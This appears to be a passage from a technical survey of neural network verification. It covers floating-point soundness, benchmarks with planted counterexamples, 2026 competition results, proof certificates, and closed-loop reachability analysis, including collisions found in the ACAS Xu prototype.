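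The usual protection against rounding errors inside the verifier is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the interval always contains the exact real-number result. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness when it runs on an ordinary processor (CPU). In the 2026 competition it ran on a machine with a graphics processor, which it can use for large networks, so the claim doesn't automatically cover its results there.

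Outward rounding doesn't defeat the attack above. If the verifier subtracts the two large numbers first, its calculation is exact, so outward rounding has nothing to widen and the verifier declares the network safe. If it adds from left to right in 32-bit numbers, it gets a range of [0, 2] for s and correctly returns "unknown". The verdict therefore depends on whether the verifier does the arithmetic in the same order as the deployed network. Szász and colleagues proved that interval analysis and its variants have this weakness in general.

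A verifier could instead allow for every order. A standard estimate says that rounding changes a sum of n terms by at most about

(n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ × (the sum of the terms' absolute values)

in 32-bit arithmetic. For s this is about 4, enough to expose the attack. For an ordinary neuron with 1,000 terms whose absolute values add up to 100, it is about 0.006. The true error is usually far smaller, but a verifier would have to carry the larger figure through every later layer, which loosens the bounds and leaves more cases at "unknown". Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness also takes much more computation.

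### Tests with known answers

A bug in a verifier can produce a false "safe" even without rounding errors. The competition relies on other tools to refute such an answer. In 2023 Marabou reported that every problem in a vision-transformer benchmark was safe, and no tool found a counterexample. Marabou's answers later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. ACT's unconfirmed "safe" answers on vision transformers in 2026 deserve caution for the same reason.

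Problems with known answers provide a better test. SAT ReLU turns logic puzzles into networks, using the idea behind the hardness proof described earlier. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the construction. The network has two outputs:

y₁ = 1 − (the sum of the neurons that detect failed clauses)

y₂ = the sum of xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) over all inputs

For x between 0 and 1, the term x − ReLU(2x − 1) rises from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0, so y₂ is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample needs y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, so its inputs must solve the puzzle. If the puzzle has no solution, any set of inputs that are all close to 0 or 1 fails some clause almost completely, so small rounding errors can't change the answer.

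The competition uses 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without. In 2026 α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 correctly.

SAT ReLU networks have only one hidden layer, so they leave much of a verifier's code untested. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained more varied networks to contain hidden counterexamples. Most verifiers first run an attack to search for counterexamples and start a proof only if it finds none, so the attack had to miss every hidden one.

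The researchers picked a point near a corner of each input ball and trained the network to misclassify it, which planted a counterexample there. They kept the margin of misclassification small because attacks found points with larger margins more easily. They also trained the network to classify correctly every other point that an attack found in the ball. Training on new attack points tended to undo what the network had learned from old ones, so they kept training it on the most recent 300 for each ball. Afterwards they ran much stronger attacks, including one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and discarded every planted counterexample that these attacks found, which left 206 across 26 networks.

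The misclassified regions are very small. On one network, with balls of radius 0.5, the nearest correctly classified point was on average 0.00026 away from the counterexample. On another, with balls of radius 0.2, the average distance was 0.00073. The benchmark also contains balls with no planted counterexample, so a developer can't assume that every problem is unsafe.

Three of the tools they tested gave false "safe" answers:

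| Tool | Type of network | Hidden counterexamples | False "safe" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | average pooling | 20 | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | average pooling | 20 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | average pooling | 20 | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | average pooling | 20 | 4 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | tanh | 18 | 10 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | vision transformer | 20 | 19 |

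PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false "safe" verdicts, but neither could run the vision transformers. No tool gave a false "safe" on plain ReLU networks. The bugs were in less common operations, whose code fewer people had tested.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Average pooling slides a window over an image and replaces the values inside it with their average. Both tools compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the window always moves by exactly its own width. When it moved by a different amount, the library gave wrong bounds without any warning. Its developers have since fixed this. Two tools that share a library can agree on a wrong answer, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi, a commercial solver.

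A developer can also test a verifier without knowing the correct verdict, by running the network on sample inputs and checking that each neuron's value lies within the bounds the verifier computed for it. A value outside its bounds reveals a bug even if the final verdict is right. ACT includes such a check. This kind of test can miss errors that show up only on inputs nobody sampled.

### When two contradictory answers are both correct

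A counterexample is easier to check than a proof, but rounding makes borderline cases hard to check. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by no more than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that allowing this tolerance changes the problem.

If the safe set for the small network is y ≤ 2, every input in the square gives a safe output. A tool might still submit x₁ = 1.00005 and x₂ = 0, an input just outside the square that gives the unsafe output y = 2.0001. If the judges tolerate that input, the counterexample is valid. But another tool has correctly proved that the square contains no counterexample, so both answers count as correct.

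The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input. The organisers run the network on the submitted input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for running networks. If the output breaks the property with no tolerance, the counterexample is correct and refutes any tool that answered "safe". If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the counterexample goes into a separate class. The tool that submitted it still earns full points, but the counterexample can't count against a "safe" answer.

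Contradictory answers can therefore both earn points in this narrow band. The organisers call the rule a compromise because ONNX Runtime also rounds, and a different version might classify a borderline counterexample differently. For a product, the relevant test is to run the counterexample on the deployed software and hardware.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Eight of the 13 tools received penalties in the regular part of the competition. The organisers' count combines wrong verdicts with missing or invalid counterexamples:

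| Tool | Penalties | Where they fell |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP |
| SuperSimple | 14 | all on SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on shear, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | both on the drawn-vehicle benchmark |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Agate's total is a poor measure of false proofs. Its developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid, and that he has since fixed it. The results fit this explanation. On safeNLP, where 662 problems have a known counterexample, Agate received 661 penalties and no credit for any counterexample.

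If another tool was penalized on a problem with no known valid counterexample, the penalty must have been for an invalid counterexample, because a "safe" answer would have counted as correct. This explains α,β-CROWN's one penalty, on a problem that no tool decided, and ACT's three on ACAS Xu, where other tools proved the networks safe.

If a valid counterexample does exist, the penalised tool may have answered "safe" falsely or found a counterexample and reported it badly. NeuralSAT's and nnenum's penalties on safeNLP seem to be mostly cases where one exists, as do SuperSimple's on SAT ReLU, but the published totals don't separate the two causes. A false "safe" is much more serious because it could let a dangerous network into use, while a badly reported counterexample only wastes an engineer's time. Penalties made up about 3% of NeuralSAT's definite answers and 4% of nnenum's, and most were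 on the small safeNLP networks.

Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v received no penalties. Vibecheck, which was mostly written by an AI agent, gave 3,108 answers without one. This is good evidence that errors are rare, although a false "safe" can still go unnoticed.

SoundnessBench makes a wrong "safe" verdict less likely to go unnoticed, though its counterexamples have become easier to find. In the 2025 edition, as Kaulen and colleagues note, every problem had a counterexample, so any "safe" answer probably meant a bug. The 2026 edition mixed safe and unsafe problems, and α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples to 45 of the 60. The organisers plan to explore scoring tools directly against known answers, instead of relying on another tool to expose an error.

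### From the checked file to the product

Even a correct proof about real arithmetic applies only to the version of the network that was checked. Engineers often convert a network to another format or quantise it before deployment, and either step can change the function it computes.

Suppose the small network has three more neurons that each repeat h₁, with output weights 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4. Their contributions cancel, so the output is still h₁ + h₂ and the proof of y ≤ 2.5 holds. If a converter rounds every weight to the nearest whole number, these three weights become 1, 0 and 0. The output is then 2h₁ + h₂, which reaches 4 at the input (1, 1). Practical formats round in much finer steps, but small changes can add up across the many weights of a large network.

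An engineer can repeat the check on the converted network or prove that its outputs stay close enough to the original's, as in the comparison of two networks described earlier. Jia and Rinard suggest using quantised networks to avoid floating-point errors. Whole-number additions give the same result in any order, as long as the numbers stay within the format's range. The verifier then has to analyse the quantised network itself, including any rounding between its layers.

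Conversion can also change how the network handles its inputs, for example by swapping two colour channels or scaling a sensor reading twice. Running both versions on the same recorded data often reveals such mistakes but may miss small differences on rare inputs. A cryptographic checksum can confirm that the product contains the file the verifier analysed, but not that the product's software interprets it as the verifier did.

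### Proofs that a separate program can check

A proof certificate makes it possible to check a "safe" verdict, just as a counterexample makes it possible to check an "unsafe" one. The verifier records the steps of its proof, and a much simpler program, the proof checker, checks them. The verifier then doesn't have to be free of bugs, because a correct checker rejects a faulty proof.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added certificates to Marabou. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), a certificate is a tree that follows the solver's search. Each branching point splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases, and each leaf contains a short proof that its case has no counterexample.

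For the small network with the limit y ≤ 2.5, the tree has three leaves, one for each case in the earlier proof that fixed the neurons' signs. The leaf in which both neurons are active has five equations:

z₁ − x₁ − x₂ = 0

z₂ − x₁ + x₂ = 0

h₁ − z₁ = 0

h₂ − z₂ = 0

y − h₁ − h₂ = 0

Multiplying each equation by −1 and adding the results gives 2x₁ − y = 0. But a counterexample would have y above 2.5, and x₁ is at most 1, so 2x₁ − y would be below −0.5. The equations therefore have no solution with an unsafe output. The certificate for this leaf is the list of multipliers, (−1, −1, −1, −1, −1).

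In general, if A holds the coefficients of the equations and x now stands for all the variables, with limits l and u, the certificate is a vector w for which

wᵀAx < 0 for every x with l ≤ x ≤ u

Any solution of the equations would have Ax = 0 and so make the left side zero, which is a contradiction. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) explains that the Farkas lemma guarantees such a vector whenever the linear constraints have no solution. The solver may have to search for the vector, but the checker only multiplies, adds and compares. The certificate must also use similar vectors to justify any tighter limits that the solver derived, such as h₁ ≤ 2.

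*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a tree can have so many leaves that the proof takes up a lot of memory, even for a small network. An ACAS Xu network has 305 weighted sums in its hidden and output layers. With one 8-byte multiplier for each, a million leaves would take up about 2.4 gigabytes, not counting the proofs of tighter limits. Checking one leaf is fast, but the checker has to go through all of them, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of leaves.

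A certificate doesn't check everything that a "safe" verdict depends on. The 2022 version of Marabou simplified each problem before it started recording the certificate, so the certificate didn't cover mistakes in that step. Some of its certificates were also incorrect, probably because of rounding, although the "safe" verdicts were right. According to *Marabou 2.0*, certificates work with only some of the tool's features.

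The checker can also be wrong. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make rounding errors too. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The developers can therefore prove that the checker is correct.

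Even with a perfect checker, the proof covers only equations over the real numbers. It doesn't show that the deployed network stays safe when its arithmetic is rounded, or that the equations match the file in the product. Still, with certificates, users would no longer have to trust the verifier, which is the largest and most complicated program involved. Ladner and colleagues list requiring proofs for "safe" answers as a longer-term goal for the competition.

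### Proofs about secret networks

A company may want to prove a property of its network to customers without showing them the weights. It can use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, to convince them that a calculation on the secret weights gave the stated result, while revealing nothing else about the weights.

These proofs work with whole numbers in a limited range, so they store a decimal such as 2.57 as 257. This loses more precision than floating point. Suppose a verifier calculates an upper bound of 2.504 for an output that must not exceed 2.5. Stored to two decimals, the bound becomes 2.50 and the check passes, even though the calculation didn't show that the output stays within the limit. The cryptographic proof is still valid, but it only proves that the company carried out this faulty check.

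Das, Ng and colleagues (2026) found in *Azkaban* that earlier systems had overlooked this gap. Their system uses interval analysis designed to remain sound despite the rounding. In the example, a sound method would round the bound up to 2.51 and return "unknown". On a fairness property, Azkaban produced proofs up to 100 times faster than the best earlier system, so sound rounding did not make the proofs slower overall in that case. A customer still needs evidence that the company's service runs the network that the proof describes.

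## Putting the network in a feedback loop

When a network controls a machine, each output changes the machine's state, and the new state supplies the next input. Errors can grow or shrink over many evaluations, and checking a single evaluation doesn't show which. A closed-loop check covers the states the machine can reach over time under the network's control.

### The closed-loop check

Control engineers call the machine the plant and describe it by a state x, a list of numbers such as position, speed and heading. At regular intervals the network N reads the state and sets a control, such as a steering angle. The plant then moves to its next state,

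x⁺ = F(x, N(x))

where F comes from the plant's equations of motion. If the system may start anywhere in the set X₀, the states it can reach after each further step are

Xₜ₊₁ = {F(x, N(x)) : x ∈ Xₜ}

The system is safe for T steps if every set from X₀ to X_T lies inside the set of safe states. A counterexample is an initial state from which the system reaches an unsafe state. Engineers often also require the system to reach a goal, such as a target position, by a deadline.

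Most plants move continuously, so F stands for the solution of a differential equation over one control period, during which the network's output usually stays constant. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, describe the procedure that most tools follow:

1. Enclose the network's outputs over the current set of states.
2. Enclose every state the plant passes through during the next control period under those outputs.
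3. Take the enclosure at the end of the period as the new set of states, and repeat.

The system is safe for the time covered if no enclosure contains an unsafe state. Wang and colleagues note that no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a system reaches a given state, so tools use enclosures and sometimes return "unknown".

| | Single-pass check | Closed-loop check |
|---|---|---|
| Object checked | the network | the network and the plant together |
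| Input set | inputs to one evaluation | initial states |
| Safe set | acceptable outputs | acceptable states |
| Time | none | a fixed period, or sometimes all future time |
| Plant model | not needed | needed |
| Meaning of "safe" | no input in the set gives an unacceptable output | no run from the initial states leaves the safe states in the time covered, if the plant model is right |

### Two controllers with the same outputs

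A plant whose state is a single number shows why the outputs alone don't settle whether a loop is safe. Let

x⁺ = x + N(x)

and let both the initial states and the safe states be the interval [−1, 1].

With the controller N(x) = x/2, every output on the initial set lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so a single-pass check with a limit of 0.5 succeeds. But the loop moves the state 1 to 1.5, so it is unsafe after one step.

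With N(x) = −x/2 and a stricter output limit of 0.4, the single-pass check fails because N(1) = −0.5. The loop is still safe forever, because x⁺ = x/2 halves the distance from zero at every step.

An output limit chosen without considering the plant is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Changing the limit would not help here, because both controllers have the same reachable set, [−0.5, 0.5], so they both pass or both fail whatever safe set of outputs is chosen. They differ only in which output they produce for each state. An engineer can use the plant's equation to derive a condition that accounts for this difference, as the next section explains.

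### How the enclosures grow

The second controller also shows the main technical difficulty of closed-loop checks. Suppose a tool encloses the network's outputs, then adds them to the states as if the two were independent. Adding states in [−1, 1] to outputs in [−0.5, 0.5] gives [−1.5, 1.5]. On that interval the outputs range over [−0.75, 0.75], so the next enclosure is [−2.25, 2.25].

| Steps | True set | Enclosure |
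|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| 1 | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−1.5, 1.5] |
| 2 | [−0.25, 0.25] | [−2.25, 2.25] |
| 10 | about [−0.001, 0.001] | about [−57.7, 57.7] |

The range of outputs is exact for each interval the tool considers, so a tighter single-pass method would give the same result. The error comes from including combinations of state and output that cannot occur, such as state 1 with output 0.5, which the network gives only at −1. These enclosures are the true reachable sets of the other controller, N(x) = x/2. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) explains that this approach treats the controller as an adversary, so the analysis loses the controller's stabilising effect.

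The remedy is to enclose the network as a function of the state instead of enclosing only its range. A ReLU network can compute the second controller as

N(x) = ½ ReLU(−x) − ½ ReLU(x)

On [−1, 1], the zonotope method described earlier gives

N(x) = −x/2 + e, with e between −¼ and ¼

Adding the state gives x⁺ = x/2 + e, which lies in [−0.75, 0.75]. This interval is wider than the true set but still inside [−1, 1]. Every state in [−1, 1] therefore stays in [−1, 1] at the next step, so this one calculation proves the loop safe forever.

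Jafarpour and colleagues similarly use linear bounds on the network. Their method keeps only the linear part of the dependence between state and control, which takes little computation. They ran it on a platoon of vehicles with up to 200 state variables.

### Keeping the dependence over many steps

For a nonlinear plant, linear formulas may fit poorly. A Taylor model encloses a function by a polynomial plus an interval that covers the remaining error:

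p(x₀) + [a, b]

The formula −x/2 + [−¼, ¼] is a simple example of a polynomial plus an interval. In a longer analysis, the polynomial expresses the current state in terms of the initial state x₀ and time, so the tool can still track which states belong to the same run after many steps. The polynomial also keeps the relation between coordinates, such as position and speed, that a box discards at every step.

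The network and the plant can share this representation. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses CROWN to bound the controller and Taylor models to describe the plant's motion. It adds the control to the state as an extra variable with zero rate of change, because the control stays constant until the next reading.

Polynomial zonotopes, described earlier, keep the dependence through their shared coefficients. Unlike the variables of a Taylor model, these coefficients do not have to represent the initial state.

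A third approach joins the steps into one calculation. Li and colleagues treat one step of the network and the plant as a single computation graph, so linear bound propagation applies directly. A tool can chain several such steps and carry the bounds back to the initial states. If the plant is affine and the network uses ReLUs, T steps form one ReLU network containing T copies of the controller. Any single-pass tool for ReLU networks can check it, but the number of neurons that may need splitting is also T times as large.

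Keeping the dependence doesn't remove the error. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) gives an example computed with POLAR, the predecessor of POLAR-Express. The error interval of the network's Taylor model grew from [−0.98, 0.98] at the third step to [−4.47, 4.47] at the fourth. A wider set of states makes the polynomial less accurate, and the resulting error widens the next set.

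Part of this comes from the choice of polynomial. A Taylor expansion fits best near one point, but the tool needs a polynomial that fits across the whole set. Chebyshev polynomials spread the error over the whole interval. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* compares the two on the function 1/(1 + 25x²) over [−1, 1]. At degree 10, the Taylor enclosure was 30 million times as wide as the true range, and the Chebyshev enclosure was 1.3 times as wide. The example favours Chebyshev polynomials because the Taylor series diverges over most of that interval. On plants whose equations are polynomials, the two methods give identical results. In some feedback loops with sharp sigmoid functions, switching to Chebyshev polynomials produced a proof where the result had been "unknown".

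A controller that reads the state more often can usually correct deviations sooner, but the verification tool then has to analyse more steps to cover the same time, and each step adds some error. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) reports that in earlier studies, raising the control frequency shrank the region that could be proved safe.

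ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues instead analyse a controller that acts continuously. They divide the state space into cells and replace the network in each cell with a linear formula plus an allowance for the formula's error. They then compute which cells the plant can move to from each cell. Starting from the initial cells, they follow these links until no new cells appear. The collected cells contain every state the system can reach, so the result holds for unlimited time. They applied this method to the aircraft-taxiing network with its image generator, so the generator's limits described earlier also apply.

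Step-by-step enclosures are less suited to proving safety over unlimited time. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) argues that their errors prevent proofs that cover the whole region a controller could keep safe. Near the edge of that region, even a slightly oversized enclosure includes states from which no control can prevent a failure.

### Collisions in the ACAS Xu prototype

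The ACAS Xu networks show how far a set of single-pass proofs can be from a safe system. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the networks together with a model of the two aircraft. They made assumptions that favour the networks:

- The intruder flies straight at constant speed.
- The sensors are perfect.
- The aircraft under control keeps a constant speed and follows each advisory exactly and at once.

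A real system has to cope with worse conditions, so a collision in this model is strong evidence of a fault in the design.

Bak and Tran searched backwards from collisions, which they defined as a horizontal distance under 500 feet with no vertical separation. Backward analysis usually requires finding all the inputs that lead to a given output, a known difficulty according to Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*. Bak and Tran avoided it by rounding each state to a grid before the network reads it. The rounded, or quantised, system has a finite number of network inputs, so they could run the network on each one. The search works as follows:

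1. Divide all the collision states into small sets.
2. For each set and each advisory that could have led to it, compute the exact set of states one second earlier. The motion is linear while an advisory lasts, so this takes one matrix multiplication on a star set.
3. Run the networks on the grid points that cover this earlier set, and keep only the parts where they would have given that advisory.
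4. Repeat from what remains. If nothing remains, these collisions cannot happen in the quantised system. If the search gets back to aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's operating range, it has found a complete path to a collision.

The search began with a coarse grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which divided the collisions into about 1.27 million sets. It usually found a path to a collision in less than a minute. A collision in the quantised system might be an effect of the rounding, but replaying the initial states with the original networks also produced collisions.

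In one case, the aircraft flew at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The networks advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the two still collided. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range might prevent this, though extending it would probably require retraining the networks.

In a more worrying case, an intruder was approaching from behind at 1,100 feet per second, and the slower aircraft had already cleared the intruder's path. They would not have collided without the system, but the networks then advised a right turn and kept the slower aircraft turning right for nearly a minute, until the two were 254 feet apart.

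A third collision involved a slow intruder, flying at 390 feet per second, and took 159 seconds to develop. Late in the encounter, the advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right" just as the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft. At that point, the angle for the intruder's direction jumps from −π to π, although the aircraft have barely moved. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision.

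These results are consistent with the proofs by Katz and colleagues that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. Those properties don't apply to the encounter from behind, because the intruder is never directly ahead. The harmful turn also began when the aircraft were more than 54,000 feet apart, while property 3 covers only distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet. An engineer could add a rule against turning in that situation, but would first need to know that the turn leads to a collision, which can't be determined from the network alone.

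Random simulation finds some of these failures but misses many of the unusual ones. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters under the same ideal assumptions. Batches averaged about 17 collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when they started at different altitudes, because a collision then also required the right timing. In 150 million runs at the same altitude, no collision involved a network-controlled aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

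Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft that could not get out of the way, so Bak and Tran restricted its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With a finer grid of 250 feet and 50 feet per second, they proved that the quantised system has no collisions. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second the proof failed, and they found that the original networks allowed a collision at 964 feet per second. The aircraft ended 498.5 feet apart, which only just counts as a collision.

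The proof for fast aircraft applies to the quantised system and not to the original networks, so an engineer using it would have to build the rounding into the product. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in less than half a second, so a collision between two checks could go unnoticed. Bak and Tran say the analysis could be extended to continuous time by enlarging the sets.

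In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues defined ten encounters at equal altitude, each with a range of initial positions, for example 5,000 feet either way along one axis and 200 feet along the other. Two tools that use star sets proved all ten safe. By comparison, the interval method of Clavière and colleagues had proved only 75% of the area safe for intruders approaching from the side.

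Both results can be right because they cover different initial states. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say their ten encounters are not meant to cover the whole state space. They also assume a new advisory every two seconds instead of every second, so even the same encounter could end differently in the two models.

### What the 2026 competition solved

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of an annual competition for closed-loop tools. Four tools took part. The 12 benchmarks include cars, pendulums, aircraft and a spacecraft, and some have several controllers or initial conditions, making 23 problems in all.

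| Tool | Results reported | Requirement proved | Violation found | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

One of CORA's 14 proofs is for an initial set that its developers shrank to 40% of its original width in every dimension. The results table lists a violation for immrax in a problem about the orientation of a rotating body, but according to the text, immrax proved the requirement.

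Five of CORA's seven violations come from VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. To pass the check, the aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart in height for ten seconds. The aircraft are still 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation when the check ends, so these violations don't show that the aircraft would collide.

A counterexample is harder to confirm in a loop than in a single pass, because the tool has to solve the plant's equations, and an ordinary simulation solves them only approximately. When CORA finds a simulated run that breaks the requirement, it therefore confirms the violation by enclosing that run using reachability analysis.

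Running times range from less than a thousandth of a second to nearly an hour. These are some of the harder problems, with two easier ones for comparison:

| Problem | State variables | Time covered (control steps) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 6 | 5 s (50) | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot navigation, controller trained on sets | 4 | 6 s (30) | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
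| Robot navigation, ordinary controller | 4 | 6 s (30) | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 1 s (20) | unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s (50) | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s (500) | 227 s, smaller initial set | unknown | no result |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s (40) | unknown | no result | unknown |

The networks have at most five hidden layers and 1,000 neurons, far fewer neurons than some networks that single-pass tools have handled. The number of control steps often matters more than the size of the network. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the requirement covers 500 steps. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that these frequent steps loosen the enclosures. On the docking problem, CORA's simulated runs look stable, but its enclosure "explodes". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty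 to the safety requirement, a nonlinear speed limit that depends on the distance to the other craft.

Tools often succeed by splitting the initial set, as in single-pass checks. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's initial states into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only for an initial set a hundred times narrower in each of six dimensions.

On the navigation problem, the training method made a large difference to verification. One controller was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other was trained on sets of states instead of single points. CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces for the first controller and 25 for the second, and CORA was about 180 times faster on the second.

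Sasaki and colleagues reused the benchmarks from 2025 and got nearly the same results. The main improvement was speed. JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14 after its developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries.

### Branch and bound through time

The benchmarks stayed the same, so they also allow a comparison with CLIPPER, a branch-and-bound method for feedback loops from *Closing the Loop*. CLIPPER unrolls the loop into one graph with a copy of the network and the plant for every step. It encloses the plant's nonlinear equations between linear bounds, much as linear bound propagation does for a neuron, so the same backward pass can go through both the network and the plant.

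CLIPPER first computes a box of reachable states for each step. This is fast but discards the dependence between steps. If the boxes are too loose, it uses them as ranges for a tighter calculation that carries linear bounds back to the initial states. If the result is still too loose, it can fix the sign of a neuron's input, as in a single-pass check, or split the states at an intermediate step. Splitting at an intermediate step, which the usual input splitting does not do, helps when the set becomes wide only partway through the run. On two benchmarks, with 96 pieces each, allowing such splits made the final enclosure 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial states.

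*Closing the Loop* tests this on 12 problems from the 2025 competition, after replacing continuous motion with discrete time steps. Eight of the requirements hold in this version. CLIPPER proved six of them and CORA five, but neither proved the requirement for the quadrotor or the docking problem. CLIPPER took 0.5 seconds on the car-following problem, and CORA took 60.

Converting the plant to discrete time assumes that its rate of change stays constant throughout each step, which can alter the verdict. Three requirements that CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved in continuous time fail in discrete time, two for a cart on a spring and one for a pendulum. The pendulum requirement also fails in immrax's model, which lets the network update its output continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds. The network is the same in each case, so the verdicts differ because of the model of the plant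 and the timing of its control.

CORA was faster on the navigation problems and on a steering problem in which the direction of travel turns. CLIPPER stores each set of states as a box with fixed axes, so a rotating set produces the wrapping effect described earlier, and CLIPPER needs more splits to make up for the lost precision. On the ordinary navigation controller, CLIPPER took 865 seconds and CORA took 265.

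## What a safe output proves about the whole system

A single-pass check can prove a whole system safe if the engineer derives the safe set of outputs from the plant. For the scalar plant of the previous section, x⁺ = x + N(x), the limit on the outputs has to depend on the state, because the same output can be safe in one state and unsafe in another. No fixed limit could separate the safe controller from the unsafe one.

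### Sets that the system never leaves

A set of states is invariant if every step that starts inside it also ends inside it. If an invariant set contains all the initial states and no unsafe ones, the system is safe forever, because it starts in the set and never leaves. Proving that a set is invariant requires checking only one step from every state in it, so a one-step check can establish safety for any number of steps.

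For the scalar plant with safe states [−1, 1], staying inside means −1 ≤ x + N(x) ≤ 1, or

−1 − x ≤ N(x) ≤ 1 − x

The output must lie between −2 and 0 in state 1, and between 0 and 2 in state −1. The controller N(x) = −x/2 outputs −0.5 in state 1 and 0.5 in state −1, which are both within range. The controller N(x) = x/2 outputs 0.5 in state 1, which is above the limit of 0.

To run this check, an engineer extends the network so that it computes g(x) = x + N(x), as in the LinearizeNN benchmark. The input set and the safe set are then both [−1, 1], and any single-pass tool can do the check. For N(x) = −x/2, the zonotope calculation in the previous section already enclosed g(x) in [−0.75, 0.75], which completes the proof. Li and colleagues use the same construction in an introductory example, where a small network describes how the state changes and the tool bounds x + 0.1 N(x) over [−1, 1].

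Often the set of safe states isn't invariant under any controller. A car one metre from a wall hasn't crashed, but if it's moving towards the wall at 30 metres per second, no controller can stop it in time. The engineer then has to find a smaller set of safe states that the controller can keep the system in.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A barrier function describes such a set. It gives every state x a number b(x), and the set consists of the states where b(x) ≤ 0. It has to meet three conditions:

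- b(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state
- b(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
- b(g(x)) ≤ 0 for every state with b(x) ≤ 0

For the scalar plant, b(x) = |x| − 1 works. A tool tests the third condition by searching for a state with b(x) ≤ 0 and b(g(x)) > 0.

A Lyapunov function V proves that the system settles at a target state. V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and it falls at every step that starts away from the target. With N(x) = −x/2 and the target 0, an engineer can choose V(x) = |x|, which equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The plant, the controller and V then form one ReLU network, whose output is

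V(g(x)) − V(x) = |x/2| − |x| = −|x|/2

This is negative everywhere except at the target.

For harder plants, engineers train b or V as a second network. The training doesn't have to be reliable, because the verifier checks the conditions afterwards. A failed check rules out only that certificate, and another might still prove the same controller safe, so the six counterexamples in the cersyve benchmark described earlier don't show that six controllers are unsafe.

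Li and colleagues check a learned Lyapunov function by joining the plant, the controller and V in one computation graph. α,β-CROWN then checks the condition over a box by branch and bound. In their example the box is [−2, 2]², and the condition is

V(g(x)) − V(x) + 0.1 V(x) < 0.000001

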